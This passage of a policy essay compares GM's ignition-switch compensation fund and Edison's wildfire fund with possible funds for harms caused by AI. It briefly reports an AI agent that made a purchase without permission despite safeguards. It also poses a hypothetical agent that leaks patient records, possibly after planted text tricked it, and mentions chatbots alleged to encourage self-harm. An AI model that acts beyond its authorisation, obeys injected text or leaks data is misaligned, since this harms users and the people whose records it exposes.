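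GM had no such incentive to pay for crashes before July 2009 if the shield held, but it could not be sure the shield would hold. Royal Oakes, the Los Angeles lawyer who had warned of the risks of reopening old settlements, also told Claims Journal that the shield might fail, as it did in 2016, and leave GM to deal with those claims anyway.

GM promised to pay before any of the rulings and more than a year before the deal with prosecutors, so those outcomes did not force it to act, though the threat of them probably did. GM had known about some of these deaths for years and had dealt with them one at a time, in private, until the recall brought scrutiny from Congress and a criminal investigation. It also created no fund for the other ignition recalls, which had attracted less anger. That comparison is imperfect, because GM said the other cars were less dangerous. Still, it seems unlikely that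 GM would have offered uncapped payments without outside pressure.

It is harder to tell what deterred GM from repeating its mistakes. The defect had cost it more than $2 billion by the end of 2015, according to Reuters, including the fund and the $900 million criminal settlement. But by July 2014, Barra had removed 15 employees, appointed a head of global safety and added 35 safety investigators. The fund had not started taking claims, and the settlement was 14 months away. The recall and the public scandal seem to have changed GM's behaviour before it made its largest payments.

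### Edison's fund for the Eaton fire

Southern California Edison, an electricity company, has since used a similar approach for a much larger group of claimants. The Eaton fire burned 14,000 acres of Los Angeles County in January 2025 and killed 19 people. Many survivors sued Edison. Southern California Edison (2025) announced a compensation programme that July, before investigators had reached final conclusions about the fire.

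Feinberg and Biros have a smaller role in Southern California Edison's wildfire compensation scheme than they had at GM. The draft *Wildfire Recovery Compensation Program Protocol* says that Edison engaged them to help design the scheme. Edison makes the offers itself. It also hired the research organisation RAND to review the property values behind the payments, and GM's fund had no outside check of this kind.

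Edison kept the main terms of GM's fund. Taking part is voluntary, and people keep their right to sue until they accept an offer and sign a release. Edison also promised an offer within 90 days of a complete claim, and by late January 2026 offers were taking 30 days on average, according to Southern California Edison (2026). It used a map of the fire to decide who was eligible, rather than a list of cars as GM's fund did. Its programme also covers more than GM's, including damaged homes, lost business income and smoke damage as well as injuries and deaths.

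By 4 June 2026 Southern California Edison had offered more than $650 million, already more than GM's fund offered in total. People had accepted over 70 percent of the offers and were still considering others, according to the company's *More Than $650 Million Offered as SCE Continues Relief for Community Members*. By 31 July it had received more than 4,000 claims and paid more than 2,400 claimants (Southern California Edison, 2026). Those two figures do not give a success rate, because one claim can cover several people.

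Some Eaton Fire survivors criticised Edison's compensation programme before it opened, according to SoCal Matters' *Why Eaton Fire Survivors Are Questioning Edison's Compensation Program*. Bloomberg Government's *Edison to Open LA Fire Compensation Applications by Thanksgiving* (2025) noted that the programme would pay much sooner than a lawsuit, but perhaps less. GM's claimants faced the same choice, but Feinberg, who set their awards, did not work for GM's claims department, and GM could not overrule him. Edison drew on Feinberg's experience but did not give him that authority.

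## Could an AI company run a fund like GM's?

Edison adapted GM's approach for a wildfire, but no AI company appears to have tried it. Scholars and policy researchers have written about several kinds of compensation fund for AI harms. Four of the more detailed works draw on precedents including vaccines, banking, oil spills and nuclear power, but none uses GM's fund as its model.

### What the existing proposals copy

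*Compensation at the Crossroads* (2019), by the law professor Tracy Pearl, is the closest in subject, with a plan for self-driving cars. It never mentions GM's fund, although that fund had paid hundreds of people for car crashes a few years earlier. Pearl described BP's oil-spill fund as the only private one in the United States. She rejected the private model because a company at fault might run its own fund without supervision, and the public might never learn about dangerous defects. GM's critics had raised much the same concerns.

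As a model, Pearl preferred the federal programme that uses a small tax on each vaccine dose to compensate people injured by vaccines. Under her plan, NHTSA would run a fund for crashes involving fully self-driving cars, and buyers and sellers would share a tax on each car. Victims would have to apply to the fund first, but they could turn down its offer and sue.

She estimated the tax from national crash figures. If self-driving cars cut crashes by 94 percent, she reasoned, the fund would pay about $2 billion a year, or $270 for each car sold at the sales forecast for 2040. There is a slip in the arithmetic. A 94 percent cut in 35,000 fatal crashes leaves 2,100, but she used 1,050, and she halved the injuries in the same way. With her own average costs of $1.4 million for a death and $7,000 for an injury, the annual bill should be:

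(2,100 × $1,400,000) + (144,000 × $7,000) ≈ $3.95 billion

That comes to about $530 a car, which is still small compared with the price of a new one. Pearl could make this estimate because the government counts car crashes, but nobody has comparable figures for chatbots.

Courts generally hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, and some AI systems behave in ways nobody could foresee. To address this gap in the law, *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposed guarantee schemes like those in finance, with the AI industry paying at least part of the cost. The schemes would pay people whose lawsuits had little chance of succeeding, and ordinary liability would continue for everyone else.

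*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It draws on no-fault car insurance, the vaccine programme and the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers harms that cross borders and draws on precedents from vaccines, financial crises and nuclear accidents.

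Most of these precedents are standing arrangements that governments set up to cover future harm, often with money from a whole industry. GM paid alone, for harm that had already happened, under rules it had commissioned. That difference probably explains why these papers use other precedents instead of GM's fund. It also means they offer no direct support for a GM-style fund, although several of their objections apply to one.

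### The claims AI companies already face

OpenAI has the most obvious reason to consider a fund. By early September 2026 it faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and wrongful death, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). Thirty of them were new suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police about the suspected shooter. OpenAI denies this, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

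*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs or groups of plaintiffs brought further complaints in one week of October. A victims' fund could not end the states' cases, because a release binds only the person who signs it. GM's fund did not stop prosecutors from charging the company.

Few AI incidents have led to payment. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents in a public database and found compensation in 65, about 6 percent. AI companies paid in 53 of those cases. The party responsible issued at least a public statement in 541 incidents.

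The 6 percent figure is rough. The database relies mainly on news reports, so it misses private settlements, and it includes many incidents in which nobody had an obvious claim to money. Xiao and colleagues also used a language model to sort the incidents, and its labels for the responses matched human reviewers' labels 87 percent of the time. Even so, an injured person could not count on an AI company to pay voluntarily.

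Insurance may fill part of the gap. Insurers at Lloyd's of London have begun to cover some AI risks, and others are testing policies for losses from false statements by chatbots, according to Tran. These policies suit cases with a known victim and a limited loss, such as that of the Canadian passenger who bought full-price tickets after Air Canada's chatbot gave him the wrong rule on bereavement fares. Insurers have much less information for pricing the risk of a wave of deaths or a failure that hits thousands of businesses at once.

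Anthropic, another AI company, has promised a 5 percent stake to a "public benefit fund" and named the labour market as one possible focus, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). A fund that helps workers adjust to AI would do different work from GM's, which decided individual claims for injury.

### Two test cases

GM's fund was manageable because Feinberg had a known defect, a fixed list of cars and a quick way to screen out most crashes. He could also put a price on the injuries, and GM could afford to pay. Those conditions hold unevenly for AI:

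| | GM's switch | Death after chatbot conversations | Data breach by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identifiable defect | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Closed list of products | Models and years | Model versions and dates | The agent involved and the records exposed |
| Sign of causation | Airbag that did not inflate | No equivalent | Access logs, but only for the breach itself |
| Harm with a price | Yes | Yes for death, harder for mental injury | Yes for stolen money, harder for lost privacy |
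| One payer able to pay | Yes | Usually | Often several possible payers |

#### A death linked to a chatbot

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three negligence lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. A fund could calculate an award for a death like this fairly easily, because GM's formula did not depend on what had gone wrong with the car and it covered teenagers with no earnings. If the company runs the chatbot itself, it is also the obvious payer.

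The list of products would take more work, because a chatbot changes often and two people using the same version can have very different conversations. But if a company withdrew one version because it had encouraged users to harm themselves, it could open a fund for conversations with that version between two dates, much as GM limited its fund to certain model years. Most of the deaths in dispute would probably not fit that description.

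Causation is the biggest obstacle. A failed ignition switch could explain why an airbag did not deploy, although the airbag alone did not prove that the switch had failed. A suicide can have many causes, and a disturbing conversation beforehand does not establish which of them mattered. Feinberg could ignore a driver's speeding because he had separate evidence about the switch, but an administrator who ignored everything else in a dead teenager's life would have little evidence for deciding the claim.

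The vaccine programme offers a possible solution. It presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is listed in its table and appeared within the time limit given there. An AI fund could similarly presume that a chatbot contributed to a suicide if, within a set number of days before the death, it had given the person instructions for suicide or discouraged them from seeking help. The fund would pay some families whose relative would have died anyway, and it would miss people harmed by months of less explicit conversation. GM's airbag rule made both kinds of error too, but doctors and engineers know far more about vaccines and airbags than anyone yet knows about how chatbots affect people at risk of suicide.

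The company would also hold much of the evidence. A GM claimant could look for the police report, photographs or the car itself, but chat logs are normally stored on the company's servers. Users can usually see past conversations in their accounts, but a parent may not have the password, and the user may have deleted the conversations. The company's internal safety warnings would be even harder to get. The main allegation in the Tumbler Ridge cases concerns what OpenAI's staff recommended and who overruled them, which the suspect's conversations alone would not show.

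A fair protocol would therefore need a term that GM's did not. As soon as someone applied, the company would have to preserve the full logs and give them to both the administrator and the family, along with a record of which version had produced each answer. If the company had lost or deleted the logs, the administrator should presume that they supported the claim. Otherwise missing evidence would count against families, as it did against many of GM's claimants.

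The Tumbler Ridge cases raise a further difficulty, because most of the victims were not harmed by their own use of ChatGPT. GM's fund also paid pedestrians and people in other cars, but a car that stalls and hits a pedestrian involves no separate crime. A fund for shootings would have to decide whether and how much a company should pay for what a user chose to do, and courts are better placed to decide that than an administrator hired by the company.

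#### A data breach by an agent

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to reorganise its patient records, and the agent copies 200,000 of them to a public website. Haykel reports no such case, but does report a smaller failure from February 2025. OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards OpenAI had designed to prevent such purchases.

Claims from the hospital breach would in some ways be easier to administer than claims from the chatbot death. The hospital could work out whose records the agent had exposed, and access logs might show who had downloaded them. A fund could write directly to the people whose records were exposed and accept most claims without more evidence. GM, by contrast, had to write to millions of owners, very few of whom had ever crashed because of the switch.

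But the logs would prove only that the records had leaked. If a criminal opened a bank account in a patient's name six months later, the details might have come from another breach. The fund could avoid disputes over the source by paying everyone whose records leaked a small fixed sum, with more for people who could document a loss soon after the leak. Haykel suggests starting with an even narrower trial scheme, for unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount made by financial agents.

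An AI company's fund would have to pay for the non-physical harm that GM's left out. Most victims of a data breach suffer financial loss, anxiety or a loss of privacy, so a company that copied GM's protocol exactly would pay almost none of them.

It would also have to settle who pays. The AI developer might blame the hospital for giving the agent too much access, and the hospital might blame the developer's safeguards. An outsider might have planted text that tricked the agent. The developer and the hospital could agree in their contract to pay patients first and divide the bill later. Without such an agreement, a developer running the fund alone would have a strong reason to reject claims it thought someone else should pay.

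The breach is the better of the two cases for a fund. Most of the claims would be too small to justify separate lawsuits, and the administrator could decide them in bulk. Class actions can also handle small claims, so the fund would be worth having only if it were quicker or paid more.

### A disaster larger than the company

A promise to pay claims without a cap is reliable only if the company has enough money to pay them. GM had far more cash and credit than its fund would need, so there was little reason to worry that the money would run out. An AI system that disabled a power grid or helped someone cause a deadly epidemic could do more damage than its developer could pay for. The developer might then go bankrupt, leaving claimants in the same position as people who had crashed before GM's bankruptcy sale.

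A company could reduce this risk by setting money aside. BP committed $20 billion to an account for its oil-spill fund, but it did so after the spill, when it knew roughly what had happened and still had the money. An AI company would need to put the money out of reach of its other creditors before a disaster, and few companies would choose to tie up billions of dollars for an event that might never happen.

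Tran describes a more developed system for nuclear power. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators strictly liable and required them to buy private insurance, backed by federal guarantees. The Paris Convention, an international agreement, now requires at least €700 million of private cover for an accident, which would have been enough to pay GM's whole bill. National governments add at least €500 million and the member countries together add at least €300 million, for a minimum of €1.5 billion.

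The nuclear model works partly because each plant has one operator with substantial assets. An AI product may combine one company's model with another company's software, and the business that deploys it may be a start-up. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should back private AI companies, since the companies would keep the profits while the public bore the largest losses. Neither objection rules out compulsory insurance. But governments would have to require any form of cover before a disaster, and a voluntary fund opened afterwards cannot replace it.

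### How a fund would fit with the law

A voluntary fund leaves the law as it is and gives claimants an alternative to suing. Americans who sue an AI company usually have to prove negligence, because courts have tended to treat software as a service, which keeps it outside many of the rules for defective products. Haykel notes that this may be changing. A fund that ignored fault would help people who could not prove negligence. But when lawsuits are weak, a company also has less reason to open a fund.

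Under stricter laws, however, AI companies would expect to lose more cases and might offer better terms to avoid them. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Strict liability for AI companies is also gaining support, though Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that it might not work and could discourage developers from releasing open-source models.

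Even under strict liability, a family would normally still have to show that a defect in the chatbot caused the death. A fund could be more lenient about proof of causation, as Feinberg was when he accepted circumstantial evidence.

Other lawmakers have proposed protecting developers from liability, and Haykel discusses two of their bills. California's SB 813 would shield developers that submit to outside audits, and the federal RISE Act would give a narrower shield to those that publish enough about their products. A company with that protection would have less to gain from paying people to give up their right to sue. GM did pay people who seemed unable to sue, but only under intense public pressure.

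The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive gives member states until 9 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. It treats software as a product and does not require claimants to prove carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, which could include chat logs, and can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases that are too technically complex for the claimant to prove. Tran sees these changes as a response to the disadvantages that people harmed by AI face in court. The EU considered a separate directive on AI liability but never adopted it.

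The directive would help a bereaved family more than the hospital's patients. It covers death, medically recognised psychological harm, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not data leaks, so the patients would have to rely mainly on European data-protection law. An AI company that wanted one fund for several countries would therefore be making offers to people with very different chances in court. If it paid everyone the same, the people with the strongest legal rights would be the most likely to refuse.

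### Would a fund make companies less careful?

Haykel warns that companies may spend too little on safety if a collective fund will pay for the harm they cause. Pearl reports a similar criticism of BP's fund, that relieving a polluter of full liability could lead to further disasters. Defenders of a GM-style fund can reply that GM financed its fund itself, without a cap, so every additional eligible death cost it more money.

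A company has less financial reason to prevent harm when other companies share the bill. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million and would prevent 20 deaths, and a fund would pay $3.2 million for each death, close to the minimum average for GM's most serious claims. A company that pays for all 20 deaths would save $64 million by adopting the measure, more than it costs. If ten companies share the bill equally, it would save only $6.4 million and have no financial reason to act. The warning about collective funds is therefore sound, unless the fund charges dangerous companies more or recovers its money from them afterwards, as the oil-spill fund tries to do.

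The reply holds only if the company pays for nearly all the harm. If half of the 20 families lacked the evidence to claim, the company in the example would save $32 million, and the safety measure would no longer pay for itself. Leaving some products out of the fund has the same effect, except where people harmed by those products can sue. And once the damage exceeds everything the company owns, further damage costs it nothing, whatever it has promised.

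A company decides how much to spend on safety before anyone is hurt, but it decides whether to open a fund afterwards. It will usually open one only if it expects the fund to cost less than the alternatives, counting damage to its reputation. Claimants who accept payment also sign releases, which spare the company punitive damages. The option of a fund can therefore lower the expected cost of carelessness, even if the fund has no cap. But a fund may also add to the cost by paying people who could never have won in court, as GM's did for many of the crashes before its bankruptcy sale.

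A fund like GM's probably does little harm to safety while people remain free to sue, but it could do more harm if it replaced lawsuits. In addition to payments, Pearl's scheme would require carmakers to share safety data with NHTSA and fix the problems the agency found, or lose the fund's protection. An AI company could voluntarily accept a similar condition by letting the fund's administrator report dangerous patterns in the claims to a regulator, including any that suggested problems with products the fund didn't cover.
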